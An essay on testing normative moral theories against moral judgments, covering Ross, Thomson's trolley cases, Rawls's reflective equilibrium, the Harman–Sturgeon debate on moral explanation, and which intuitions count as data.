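# Testing Moral Theories as Predictive Models, and What Counts as Their Data

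## What it means to test a moral theory against data

Normative ethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with which acts are right or wrong, and why. A moral theory is a set of principles that gives a general answer. Philosophers have proposed many conflicting theories. One way to choose between them, borrowed from the sciences, is to compare what each theory implies about particular cases with what people judge about the same cases. Agreement counts in a theory's favour, and disagreement counts against it.

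Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gave a simple example of how to test a moral theory. Suppose you have made a promise to A, and keeping it would give A 1,000 units of good. Breaking it would let you give 1,001 units to B, to whom you have promised nothing. All the other consequences are of equal value. Nobody can measure good this finely, as Ross admitted, but the numbers simplify the case. Act utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most good, implies that you should break the promise to gain one unit. On Ross's own theory, having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it, so you should keep it unless breaking it would do much more good.

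Ross expected his readers to agree that keeping the promise is not wrong here. Their answer is a verdict, a judgment that a particular act in a particular case is right, wrong, permitted or required. This verdict fits Ross's theory and contradicts act utilitarianism. If it is true, act utilitarianism is false, because the theory allows no exceptions. How strongly it counts against the theory therefore depends on how far one trusts it. A utilitarian can answer that keeping promises is a very useful habit, so breaking one feels wrong even in an artificial case where it does slightly more good. The utilitarian must then explain why this judgment deserves less trust than others. Much of the method consists of finding principled ways to settle such disputes.

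Some cases can't favour one theory over the other because both theories make the same prediction about them. Ross also imagined a trivial appointment with a friend, which you could break to prevent a serious accident. Both theories imply that you should break it, and they differ only over the reason.

### Three theories and three cases

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would produce more good, whoever receives it. Promises and personal ties matter only through their effects. Some utilitarians count only pleasure as good, while others, including Ross's main opponents, G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, count other things as well.

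A Kantian theory starts from how one may treat people. One of Immanuel Kant's formulas requires you to treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means, even when breaking this rule would produce a better total result.

Ross's theory is pluralist, meaning it has several basic duties and no single principle underlying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to promote the general good, and not to harm others. Ross called them prima facie duties because each counts for or against an act, but another may outweigh it. He offered no formula for weighing them.

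Much of the argument over moral theories relies on a few imagined emergencies. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes three that philosophers still use.

In the bystander case, a trolley is heading for five workmen. Its brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. You are standing at a switch that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one workman. Thomson judged that you may throw the switch.

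In the footbridge case, you are on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man. You can stop the trolley from killing five people on the track only by pushing him into its path, which will kill him. Everyone Thomson asked said that you may not push him.

In the transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man of the right blood type has come in for a yearly check-up. The surgeon could save all five by cutting him up for his organs, but the young man refuses consent. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

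In all three cases, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does nothing. If nothing else is at stake, act utilitarianism implies that the agent should act in each. This conflicts with the verdicts on footbridge and transplant. It also fits the bystander verdict imperfectly, because act utilitarianism says you must throw the switch, whereas Thomson sided with people who think that you may but need not. The theory's prediction will therefore count as correct if the tester records the bystander verdict as "permitted", but as incorrect if the tester records it as "permitted but not required".

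Other principles also conflict with judgments about the same cases. Philippa Foot, whose original trolley story had a driver instead of a bystander, held that the surgeon may not operate because killing one is worse than letting five die. Thomson applied this principle to the bystander, who kills one person if he throws the switch and lets five die if he does nothing. The principle therefore forbids him to throw it. Thomson assumed that he may, so she concluded that the principle is false.

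Thomson next tried the Kantian idea. The surgeon seems to use the young man, while the bystander does not seem to use the workman on the side track. To make "use" more exact, she asked whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand. Only the bystander could, so thus far the idea separates the cases correctly. Thomson then changed the bystander case so that the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley would hit the five if the one man's body did not stop it. Now the bystander needs the man there, just as the surgeon needs his donor. Yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and judged that the bystander may still turn the trolley. A Kantian could reject that verdict, and Thomson noted that some people do feel more uneasy about the loop than about the original bystander case.

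Like the loop verdict, the verdict on the bystander is shaky. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reports that by 2008 Thomson had changed her mind about the bystander and argued that people had been wrong to think he may turn the trolley. If she was right the second time, her counterexample to Foot's principle fails. The number of lives at stake in the case was the same in 1985 and 2008, but the verdict had changed, and with it the standing of every theory tested against it.

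### Intuitions, considered judgments and data

When most people hear the transplant story, operating seems wrong to them before they think of any principle. They have a moral intuition, meaning that a moral claim seems true to them although they have not inferred it from other beliefs. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that someone makes under good conditions, such as calm, adequate information and no personal stake. An intuition may not hold up under those conditions. The data are the judgments we test a theory against, and some of them may be false.

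Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, treats each data point as a pair of an input and an output. The input is a set of descriptive facts about a case, such as a trolley, a switch, and five people on one track and one on the other. It includes nothing about what anyone may or should do. The output is the moral verdict. In the transplant case, the input is the surgeon's situation and the output is the judgment that it would be wrong to kill the patient. Philosophers usually have many such pairs in mind before they build a theory to fit them.

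"Prediction" also has a special sense here. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes the same usage in the philosophy of logic, where Ben Martin defends a view called "predictivism". For Martin, to predict is to derive results from a logical theory that one can check against judgments. In this sense, a moral theory predicts that operating on the young man is wrong. It does not forecast how many people will say so, which is a question for psychologists, and it could be true even if most people rejected its verdicts.

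Moral predictions cannot be checked against the facts in the same way as scientific ones. Powers compares the ethicist with someone who builds a model of the weather. If the model predicts clouds and the sky is clear, the builder can see that it failed, but nobody can see whether it is right to turn the trolley. Powers assumes that there are moral facts and sets aside how anyone could check predictions against them directly. In practice, then, people's moral judgments stand in for the facts. A theory that fits those judgments perfectly may have captured what is right, or only a mistake that everyone in the sample shares.

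### Moral models and moral laws

Normative ethics has traditionally aimed to find moral laws, which are universal principles without exceptions. Powers doubts that many ethicists would bet on having found one, and proposes that they can also build moral models, which are more modest. A moral model takes descriptive facts about a case as input and outputs predictions about the moral facts.

On the standard picture, moral laws help make acts right or wrong. If there is a moral law against lying, then the law, together with the facts that make a remark a lie, makes the remark wrong. A predictive model, even one that never erred, would not make anything right or wrong and would only give people access to moral facts that hold without it.

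Powers compares moral theories to models in the natural sciences. Biologists have no law of membranes, but they can predict when a substance will get through a cell membrane by using a model of its structure. Particle physicists rely on the Standard Model, which predicted the Higgs boson but does not account for some physical phenomena. Models like these simplify and may be false in places. Two useful models of the same subject may even contradict each other.

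Some utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that in fact turns out best, while others hold that it is the one the agent could reasonably expect to turn out best. A utilitarian of the first kind thinks the second principle is false as a law, since a careful choice can end badly. Powers points out that the same person can still use it as a model. Applied to the bystander case, it predicts that turning the trolley is right. This prediction will usually agree with a judgment based on the actual results, and the agent can have it before acting.

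A failed prediction means something different for a law than for a model. A single true counterexample refutes a proposed law, and Thomson tested Foot's principle by this standard. A model can get some cases wrong and still be useful if it does well on others, just as a map can be useful without showing footpaths. A model does not explain why an act is wrong in the way a law would, but it can narrow the search for the law. If its predictions match the moral facts over some range of cases, no principle that gives different verdicts on those cases can be the law.

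### Where the idea comes from

Ross already called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", just as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he was willing to discard some of these convictions as illusions, but only when they conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection. He would not discard them just to make a theory tidier. Some critics find his list of duties untidy, but Ross thought it "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple".

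John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) turned this attitude into a procedure. It starts with competent judges, people of normal intelligence who are informed, reasonable and able to imagine other people's interests, and collects their considered judgments about real conflicts of interest. It then looks for a small set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same judgments, case by case. Rawls required that the judges not reach their judgments by consciously applying principles, since a principle cannot be fairly tested against judgments it produced. He also asked whether the principles could resolve new and difficult cases to the satisfaction of competent judges, and compared this to an empirical theory's ability to predict unknown facts. He excluded judgments about hypothetical cases, so the trolley cases would not have qualified as data.

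Rawls thought the closest parallel to ethics was the study of inductive logic, in which philosophers look for the rules behind people's judgments about evidence. Nelson Goodman, who worked on inductive logic in the 1950s, asked what could justify a rule of inference. He answered that a rule is sound if it agrees with the particular inferences people accept, and an inference is sound if it agrees with the rules. When a rule conflicts with an inference, people have to revise or reject one of them. Brun and colleagues trace the method of reflective equilibrium to Goodman. In this method, which Rawls named in 1971, one adjusts principles and judgments until they agree.

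Philosophers in this debate began using the vocabulary of models more recently, and with it came a worry familiar to scientists about overfitting. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any data, including the errors, and then predict new cases worse. Timothy Williamson published a book on this danger in 2024. According to Greco (2025), in *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, its case studies come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language. Powers applies the worry to ethics, where philosophers routinely revise principles to fit new trolley cases and have no accepted practice to guard against revising them too often.

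To carry out the whole comparison, a researcher first states what each theory predicts, then chooses which judgments to use as data and estimates how many of them are mistaken. The researcher next scores each theory on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and finds some other basis for choosing between theories that tie. If conflicts remain, the researcher revises the theories and the data together, and finally converts the result into degrees of belief.

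## Deciding what a moral theory predicts

Ethicists usually take a moral theory to be about what is right and wrong, regardless of what people think. But testers can only compare its predictions with people's judgments, and some philosophers have proposed that a theory should describe those judgments instead. It helps to decide which kind of theory is being tested before collecting data, because the same result can refute a theory meant to describe judgments without counting against one about moral truth.

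A moral theory could predict moral facts, the judgments people make, or the judgments a person would make after reflection. If act utilitarianism is read as a claim about moral facts, it predicts that the surgeon in the transplant case would be right to operate. That prediction fails if operating is wrong, but nobody can observe this directly, so the tester has to infer it from judgments that may be mistaken.

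If we treat the theory as a claim about actual judgments, it predicts that people who hear the story will say the surgeon should operate. Everybody Thomson asked said the opposite, so the prediction fails badly. Most utilitarians wouldn't mind, because they never meant to describe public opinion.

Researchers do test some principles this way. Kürthy (2019), in *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, treats a well-known philosophical principle, that people ought to do only what they can do, as a hypothesis about the human mind. Buckwalter and Turri had reported in 2015 that ordinary people do not reason this way. Kürthy criticises the design of their experiments and presents new ones in which people's judgments conform to the principle. Both sides agree that the hypothesis would fail if ordinary people said that someone ought to do something impossible. A philosopher who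 thinks the principle is true could accept that result and conclude that ordinary people are confused.

If act utilitarianism is read as a claim about reflective judgments, it predicts that someone who had considered the case, the rival theories and the arguments for each would accept that the surgeon should operate. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) held that the best account of someone's sense of justice is the one that matches their judgments after this kind of reflection. He thought that even considered judgments contain some distortions. People who meet an appealing account of their own sense of justice may revise judgments that don't fit it, especially if they can explain why they went wrong before.

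A tester has to decide how much reflection is enough. People might consider only theories that already fit most of their judgments, which would change those judgments only slightly. Or they might consider every possible theory and every relevant argument, and end up with very different views. Rawls wanted the more demanding version, but doubted that anyone could complete it. He also left open whether this reflection has an end point, and whether people who started from different judgments would reach the same one. In practice, a tester can present the well-known theories and the main arguments, then ask people for their judgments again. If they still reject the theory's verdict, that is some evidence against the prediction, though an argument they haven't heard might have changed their minds.

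### Moral theory as a kind of grammar

Rawls compared describing our sense of justice with describing the grammar of a language. English speakers know at once that "the dog chased the cat" is a sentence and "the dog the chased cat" is not, though few could give the rule. A linguist tries to write down principles that sort sentences the same way native speakers do. These principles go far beyond the grammar people learn at school, and Rawls expected the principles behind moral judgment to go equally far beyond everyday maxims. He thought they might eventually require fairly sophisticated mathematics.

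Kürthy writes that John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, has developed this comparison most fully. It draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it when tired, distracted or in a hurry. In the moral version, a system in the mind applies rules to a description of an act, such as a bored John pulling Mary's hair for fun, and produces a verdict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, researchers in this tradition think the capacity and some basic limits on its rules are innate, while culture shapes the particular morality a person develops.

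*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), by Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues, examines one candidate rule, the principle of double effect. Under this principle, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The principle distinguishes two of Thomson's cases, because the workman's death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, while hitting the man on the footbridge is the means of saving them. The researchers put a series of such dilemmas to a large number of people online and found that the justifications people gave did not always account for their judgments. If people can follow a rule without being able to state it, the tester has to infer it from their verdicts rather than ask them for their principles.

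A theory of moral competence predicts the judgments people make when nothing interferes, so a judgment that contradicts the theory counts against it only if that judgment reflects competence. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* argues that many studies of moral competence really measure performance, such as those showing that a smell can skew people's judgments. This may be true, but it also gives theorists an easy way to dismiss any result they dislike, unless they say in advance which conditions count as interference.

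Even an accurate theory of competence describes our moral sense as it is, including its faults. If everyone's moral sense favoured their own group, an accurate theory would include a rule favouring one's own group.

### Studying stars and studying thoughts about stars

One objection is that finding the rules behind people's moral judgments teaches a researcher about people but doesn't settle whether they should follow those rules. Similarly, a researcher who scans people's brains while they think about stars and take astronomy tests may learn a lot about thoughts, but nobody would call that research astronomy. Kürthy would not disagree, and holds that one can study moral judgment without taking sides on what is right.

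One reply is that moral intuitions are evidence for a moral theory, not its subject. Astronomers also rely entirely on observations, but their theories are about stars. Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, treats psychological findings as evidence in this way. Ross held that a moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature moral agents, so Schwind compares Ross's theory with Mikhail's findings about how people judge, and argues that they partly vindicate it. This argument will persuade only those who share Ross's trust in such convictions, because a utilitarian who distrusts them can accept all of Mikhail's findings and still reject Ross's theory.

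Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, denies that intuitions are evidence. According to Makin, people always query moral claims by asking "Why?" and never "How do you know?" If you say there is a raccoon in the house, I may ask how you know, and you can point to the paw prints, which are grounds for believing the raccoon is there but not the reason it is there. If you say it would be wrong to tell Jones a certain story, I will ask why, and you may answer that it would hurt her feelings, which is the reason it would be wrong.

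This seems too strong. People do ask whether to trust a moral judgment if the person making it was angry, badly informed or likely to profit, and Rawls's conditions for considered judgments address that question. But Makin has noticed a real difference. Paw prints are evidence of a raccoon because a raccoon made them, and astronomers can trust their observations because light from a star reaches the telescope. It is much less clear how an act's wrongness could cause anyone to judge it wrong.

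### Harman's burning cat

Gilbert Harman built an argument on this difference. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), he accepted that you can test a moral principle against judgments. One such principle is that you should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. Six accident victims arrive in an emergency room, and the doctor can save either the most badly injured or the other five. Saving the five seems right, which supports the principle, but the transplant case counts against it.

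Harman also accepted that people make moral observations, in the sense of forming moral opinions directly on seeing something. If you come round a corner and see children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire, you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. This leaves open what explains your having that thought.

Harman compared you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a proton that caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations alone could explain the thought equally well, it would not be evidence of a proton. To explain your thought about the cat, we have to assume that the children are burning it and that you have a certain moral sensibility, perhaps from your upbringing. We don't seem to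 need the further assumption that burning the cat is wrong, so your thought is evidence about you but apparently not about morality.

Perhaps the children are burning the cat because doing so is wrong, in which case the wrongness would help explain what you see. Harman answered that their belief that it is wrong would explain this just as well. He also considered whether ethics might resemble mathematics, since nobody can see the number 12 either. But scientists need mathematics to explain their observations, which supports it indirectly, and they never seem to need moral principles for this.

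If Harman is right, people's judgments can reveal which principles they hold, but not which principles are true.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman in *Moral explanations* (1985), and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quote the test he proposed. Under this test, an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would still have held, and we could have explained it just as well, had the assumption been false.

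Sturgeon thought that moral facts often pass this test. If Hitler had been a decent man, he would never have ordered the murder of the Jews, and nobody would now call him depraved. If slavery had been a less bad institution, the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) explains that if the children had not been doing something wrong to the cat, they would have been doing something else, such as petting it. You would then not have thought that they were doing wrong, so the wrongness seems relevant after all.

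Cline, in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, restates Harman's challenge in a way that seems to contradict this. Given the observer's moral sensibility and her beliefs about what is happening to the cat, it seems she would make the same judgment whether or not the act was wrong. But Sturgeon imagines the children doing something else that isn't wrong, whereas Harman's side imagines the cat still burning, with only the wrongness missing.

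If we suppose that the cat is still burned but that burning it isn't wrong, the moral fact fails Sturgeon's test. But Peped's *Summary*, a student guide to Sturgeon's paper, points out that physical facts also fail the test if we treat them the same way. A physicist who saw the same trail with no proton there would still have thought there was one.

If we let the act change, as Sturgeon did, the test is too easy to pass. Imagine someone who believes that every act of cruelty puts a curse on the place where it happens. If the place had not been cursed, the children would not have been burning the cat, and the believer would not have thought the place cursed. The curse passes the test, although it explains nothing. (Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, surveys the debate and discusses the limits of the test.)

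The comparison with physics helps Sturgeon more, but the help is limited. A physicist who doubts that a proton made the trail can add a magnetic field and see whether the path bends as a proton's should, whereas someone who doubts that burning the cat is wrong can consult only further moral judgments.

I think Sturgeon shows that people who already accept some moral claims can consistently use them in explanations.

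He does not show that anyone should accept them to begin with. A tester looking for moral facts must therefore show that the theory fits the judgments and also assume that the judgments tend to be true. Harman's argument is a reason to ask for a defence of that assumption.

### Why nobody infers an "is" from an "ought"

Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, argues that if moral judgments are evidence, they should sometimes count against scientific claims, yet they never seem to.

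Marine biologists have reported that fish have the behaviour and nerve structures that go with extreme pain in humans. Suppose you believe that eating fish is permissible, that causing unnecessary pain is wrong, and that you could live happily without fish. These beliefs together imply that eating fish does not cause them great pain. But it would be absurd to send this argument to the biologists as evidence against their findings. Although the conflict isn't a flaw in their studies, it might lead you to look harder for one.

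Physicists have struggled to find data that would decide whether ours is one of many universes. Barber thinks that even with the evidence so evenly balanced, the fact that one answer suits our moral views gives us no reason to favor it.

We can restate Sturgeon's apparent exceptions without taking a moral stand. For example, if an ancient regime was oppressive, that is some evidence that it soon collapsed. We can instead say that people regarded the regime as oppressive and that this moved them to resist.

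Anti-realists deny that moral judgments are a reliable source of objective truths, so they can easily explain why science ignores those judgments. Realists think moral judgments are a reliable source, so they need another explanation, which Barber illustrates with a simpler case. You want pizza and believe there is a pizzeria in the next town, so it makes sense to go there. Then you vaguely remember hearing that it has closed. You can't infer that it is open from the fact that the trip makes sense, because the trip made sense only on the assumption that it was open. Similarly, your belief that you may eat fish depended on the assumption that they don't suffer much. If God told you that eating fish is permissible, without saying why, you would have independent support for that belief, and this would be evidence against the biologists.

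This explanation requires that judgments about particular cases get all their support from general principles together with the facts. If so, those judgments can't support or undermine the principles, any more than a conclusion can support its own premises. Barber concludes that realists must begin with principles they know without relying on observation, and reason from them to judgments about cases. Cases could still help realists find out which principles they already accept.

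A tester can resist this conclusion by stating the data carefully. In the transplant case, the facts are part of the story, and the judgment is conditional: if a surgeon is in exactly this situation, operating is wrong. No discovery about real hospitals could conflict with that, so the judgment can have independent support without becoming scientific evidence. A judgment about a real surgeon would depend on that conditional judgment and the facts about the surgeon, so using it to argue about those facts would be circular, as with the pizzeria.

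Barber considers a related proposal, that only judgments about imaginary cases have independent support. He rejects it because people use the same mental capacities to judge real cases, and because they learn from real events such as visiting an abattoir. But such a visit may teach people by showing them facts they had ignored, which they could then add to a case's description. The immunity argument is more damaging to data like "eating fish is permissible", which depend on unstated factual beliefs. Testers should therefore include every relevant fact in the case before asking for a verdict.

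### The particularist objection

Testing a theory on some cases to trust it on others makes sense only if the verdicts follow a general pattern. Particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, deny that there are true universal moral principles. They point out that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If any feature can vary in this way, a theory's fit with a hundred cases may be no evidence about the next one. Makin reaches a similar position by a different argument, and argues that people are right to reject any summarizing principle that conflicts with a strongly held verdict.

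The models that Powers recommends are one answer, because they can have exceptions. A particularist could use "breaking promises is wrong" as a guide that sometimes fails.

The comparison with grammar suggests another answer. People can judge an endless variety of new cases, and Kürthy argues that we can't explain this ability without appealing to general principles in the mind. Researchers have also built statistical models that predict people's verdicts on cases that weren't used to fit the models.

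A particularist who replies that this pattern is in our judgments but not in the moral facts must accept that many of those judgments are wrong. That is awkward for particularists, because they rely on judgment to get each case right. A better reply is that the pattern exists but is too complicated for any principle that a person could state and use. Only testing such principles on new cases can show whether this is true.

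### Who should choose which target

Error theorists are anti-realists who hold that moral judgments are claims about moral facts, but that there are no such facts. On their view, no act is wrong, so every theory that predicts that some act is wrong fails. They can still ask, as a question in psychology, which theory best describes people's judgments.

Expressivists, who are also anti-realists, think that moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. They have more use for reflective judgments, since they can ask which attitudes they would keep after hearing the arguments. Sinclair argues that expressivists can also accept Sturgeon's explanations, such as the one that cites Hitler's depravity, so these explanations can't settle the dispute with realists.

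Constructivists hold that moral facts exist but depend on what people would choose or accept under certain conditions. For Rawls, the facts about justice depend on the principles people would choose in the "original position", an imagined situation in which they do not know their place in society. He then checked those principles against considered judgments in reflective equilibrium. Other constructivists identify the moral facts with whatever people would accept after ideal reflection. For them, a theory that correctly predicts these reflective judgments also gets the moral facts right.

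Realists who think that moral facts don't depend on what anyone would accept have to try to predict the facts themselves. Some of these realists are naturalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains that naturalists regard moral facts as part of the natural world and think we learn about them in broadly empirical ways, so the comparison with science suits them best. But any realist who tests theories against judgments has to explain why those judgments are a guide to the facts, and the explanation may hold for only some judgments.

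## Choosing which moral judgments count as data

The choice of which judgments count as data can determine much of a test's result before any theory is tested. Everyone Thomson asked about the footbridge case said you may not push the man, but in two later surveys, of 467 and 114 people, about 40% said that pushing him was permissible or right. A tester who uses Thomson's answers will conclude that act utilitarianism fails the case, while one who uses the surveys will find the case disputed and may leave it out.

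### Whether intuitions are evidence at all

Douglas Portmore holds that our intuitions are the data for moral theories. He defends this with phenomenal conservatism, the principle that you are justified in believing things are as they seem until you have grounds for doubt. If you seem to see a cup on the table, you may believe it is there without first proving that your eyes work. Likewise, if it seems wrong for the surgeon in the transplant case to operate, you may believe that it is wrong.

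Phenomenal conservatism is hard to reject, because anyone who argues that intuitions are worthless must start from premises that seem true to them. But this shows only that we must rely on some seemings, and moral ones may be less reliable than others. Harman could accept that the cup explains why you seem to see it and still ask how moral seemings are connected to moral facts. A phenomenal conservative will answer that lacking an explanation of why intuitions are reliable is not by itself a reason to think they are unreliable.

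Phenomenal conservatism also admits a great many intuitions as data. If slavery seems permissible to a slave owner, he starts out justified in believing that it is, at least until he considers how much he gains from it. The principle doesn't determine how much weight to give each intuition.

A tester may not need such a strong principle. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, imagines two people who want to act rightly. Jeb asks himself whether an act seems right, and Matt tosses a coin. Killoren argues that two popular arguments that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's fail, one based on the psychological origins of intuitions and the other on disagreement. Even a small advantage over the coin would be useful, just as a gambler benefits from knowing that a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time.

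Combining judgments can make up for some of their unreliability. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) describes a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence plate and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet the detective can be confident of the plate that two of them gave, since the odds against two people giving the same wrong number by chance are about 145 million to one. Agreement between moral judgments is weaker evidence. There are only a few possible verdicts, compared with billions of possible licence plates, so people will often agree by accident. People who grew up in the same culture also don't judge fully independently, much like witnesses who have talked to each other.

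In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Herman Cappelen argues that philosophers don't characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. Boghossian explains in *Philosophy without Intuitions?* that this is a claim about what philosophers do. Cappelen is not arguing that they should avoid intuitions, or that nobody has any.

Ethicists constantly use premises that happen to be intuitive, but Herok (2023) argues in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* that they never offer the fact that a verdict seems true as a reason to believe it. For example, in one version of the bystander case, you can reach the switch only by crossing land that belongs to the man on the side track, without his permission. Thomson was unsure whether you may do this, but her friends thought you could. She decided that they must be right because the property right at stake is trivial, not because of how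 many people agreed. She later changed her mind about the original case, again after an argument. Alexander Friedman had pointed out that nobody had managed to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley, and he suggested that this was because the bystander may not.

Herok compares an intuition to a detective's hunch, which can help her decide where to look for fingerprints but is not evidence in court. If her friends' answers had no weight, why did Thomson ask for them? Herok could reply that a writer needs to know which premises readers already accept, whatever their reasons.

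Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Intuitions, philosophy and experiment* (2012) answers Cappelen by defining intuitive judgments very broadly, as any that arise by a process other than explicit, conscious reasoning. This definition includes snap judgments about imagined cases, and it is hard to deny that philosophers use them. It does not refute Herok, who denies only that ethicists support a judgment by citing its intuitiveness.

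The dispute affects what a tester should collect. If verdicts are premises that an audience accepts, a theory that fits them ought to persuade that audience. If seemings are evidence, the tester needs to know how many people find the verdict true, and under what conditions. Anyone who tests theories against a survey of intuitions is using intuitions as evidence, which Herok thinks ethicists never do. In a later thesis, Herok concludes that experimental philosophy, which studies such intuitions by survey and experiment, is largely pointless. That follows only if ethicists should keep working as they do now. Someone who proposes a new method can accept Herok's account of the old one, but can't then defend the new method by saying that philosophers have always used it.

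### Cases or principles

People have intuitions about principles as well as cases. You may have the intuition that the surgeon must not operate, and also that nobody should treat a person merely as a means.

In *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, Jeff McMahan starts from cases. He advises people who are unsure about abortion to begin with related judgments they feel confident about, such as that killing an innocent adult is far worse than killing a lizard. He distrusts intuitions about substantive principles because we can't tell whether to accept a principle until we know what it implies in particular cases. He reports that his students, many of whom grew up in distant parts of the world, nearly all say that the bystander may turn the trolley and the surgeon may not operate. They usually can't explain the difference and have probably never considered such choices before.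 In his experience, people disagree more as the discussion moves from cases to theory.

McMahan admits that this is anecdotal. Students who answer in front of their teacher and each other do not answer independently, and the footbridge surveys found much more disagreement than Thomson did.

Frances Kamm relies on her verdicts about far more intricate cases, and thinks others are likely to come to share them if they consider the cases seriously. An intricate case can separate two features that usually occur together, but it also makes agreement harder to check. A respondent who disagrees may have lost track of the details, and researchers can't always tell from a short survey whether someone is confused or really disagrees.

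Huemer thinks verdicts on cases are especially open to bias because cases arouse stronger emotions than abstract principles do, and because culture and evolution are more likely to have shaped our responses to cases. For example, a society has rules about who may marry whom, but no clear position on Kant's formula.

Abstract principles have a different weakness, because people judge them by the examples that come easily to mind. For instance, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause seems true until one considers two assassins who shoot at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but if it had not been fired, the other would have killed him. Huemer thinks principles of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", have both weaknesses.

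Huemer has most confidence in what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how moral judgments can fit together but don't imply that anything is good or bad. One is that when a first outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both.

Formal principles can cause trouble for an ordinary moral view. Suppose it is wrong to harm people in a certain way even when doing so gives someone else a slightly greater benefit. One act would harm Ann in this way, so that she loses 1 unit of wellbeing and Ben gains 2. Another would harm Ben in the same way, so that he loses 1 unit and Ann gains 2. Each act seems wrong, so by the formal principle that it is wrong to do both of two wrong acts, it is wrong to do both. Yet doing both leaves Ann and Ben each 1 unit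 better off. Someone who holds the ordinary view could reject the formal principle, accept that doing both is wrong, or argue that neither act is a harm of the forbidden kind when you also do the other. The last reply has some appeal, since each person then gains more than they lose.

A tester can use judgments about both cases and principles but should not combine them into one score. Many philosophers find it intuitive that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. If the data included that principle, act utilitarianism would gain a point just because its own central claim was counted as evidence. A principle also covers countless cases, and there is no obvious way to decide how many verdicts it should count as. It is safer to score theories on their verdicts about cases and report separately any formal principles they violate.

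### Whose judgments count

Ethicists often appeal to what "we" would say without explaining who "we" are. A 2023 article on controversial intuitions compares four answers.

A tester could rely on their own intuitions alone, which makes sense for describing one person's sense of justice but not for finding moral facts. When other scientists repeat an experiment and get a different result, a theory based on the first result has to explain the difference. According to the article, ethical theories should meet the same standard.

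The intuitions of most philosophers would be a better guide than other people's only if philosophers were more reliable, which is disputed. Philosophers have also spent years with the theories being tested. As McMahan notes, commitment to a theory can gradually change someone's intuitions, and agreement between those intuitions and the theory then gives it little support.

Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, thinks that neither philosophers nor ordinary people are virtuous enough for us to rely so heavily on their judgments. Arridge would rather ask moral exemplars, people of outstanding virtue and moral understanding. This could change the data substantially, because most people regard heroic self-sacrifice as optional, while heroes often believe they had to make the sacrifice. Arridge argues that exemplars are easier to identify than some philosophers suppose. Even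 so, theories will disagree about whether some people are exemplars. A utilitarian might admire a man who gives away his savings while his own children go without, and a follower of Ross might not.

Using the majority's judgments avoids having to pick experts. But polls in the 2010s found that most Americans thought the death penalty was morally acceptable and that polyamory and cloning animals were wrong. Ethicists don't usually expect a theory to fit these views. Someone who favors using the majority's judgments could reply that these views rest on beliefs about consequences, which any theory can take into account.

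The article tests this reply with a survey of 105 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They read two stories in which someone disobeys, nobody finds out, and nothing bad happens. In one, the person ignores a boss's instruction about a button or a tie. In the other, the person breaks an arbitrary curfew set by their parents. The survey asked whether the disobedience was wrong, leaving aside any good or bad consequences, and 71% said it was in one case and 55% in the other.

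Many people, then, condemn disobedience for reasons other than its effects, but the survey doesn't show that they value obedience for its own sake. An employee who leaves off a tie after agreeing to a dress code breaks that agreement, and Ross's duty to keep promises could explain why that seems wrong. The 55% majority is also uncertain, because the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points even if the 105 people were a random sample.

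The author rejects majority judgments partly because the leading ethical theories fit them badly. Someone testing those theories can't use that reason, because it amounts to choosing the data to suit the theories. The author also points out that majority judgments are unstable. Opinion on same-sex marriage, for example, reversed within about a decade. This is a better reason, though some changes of opinion may be improvements.

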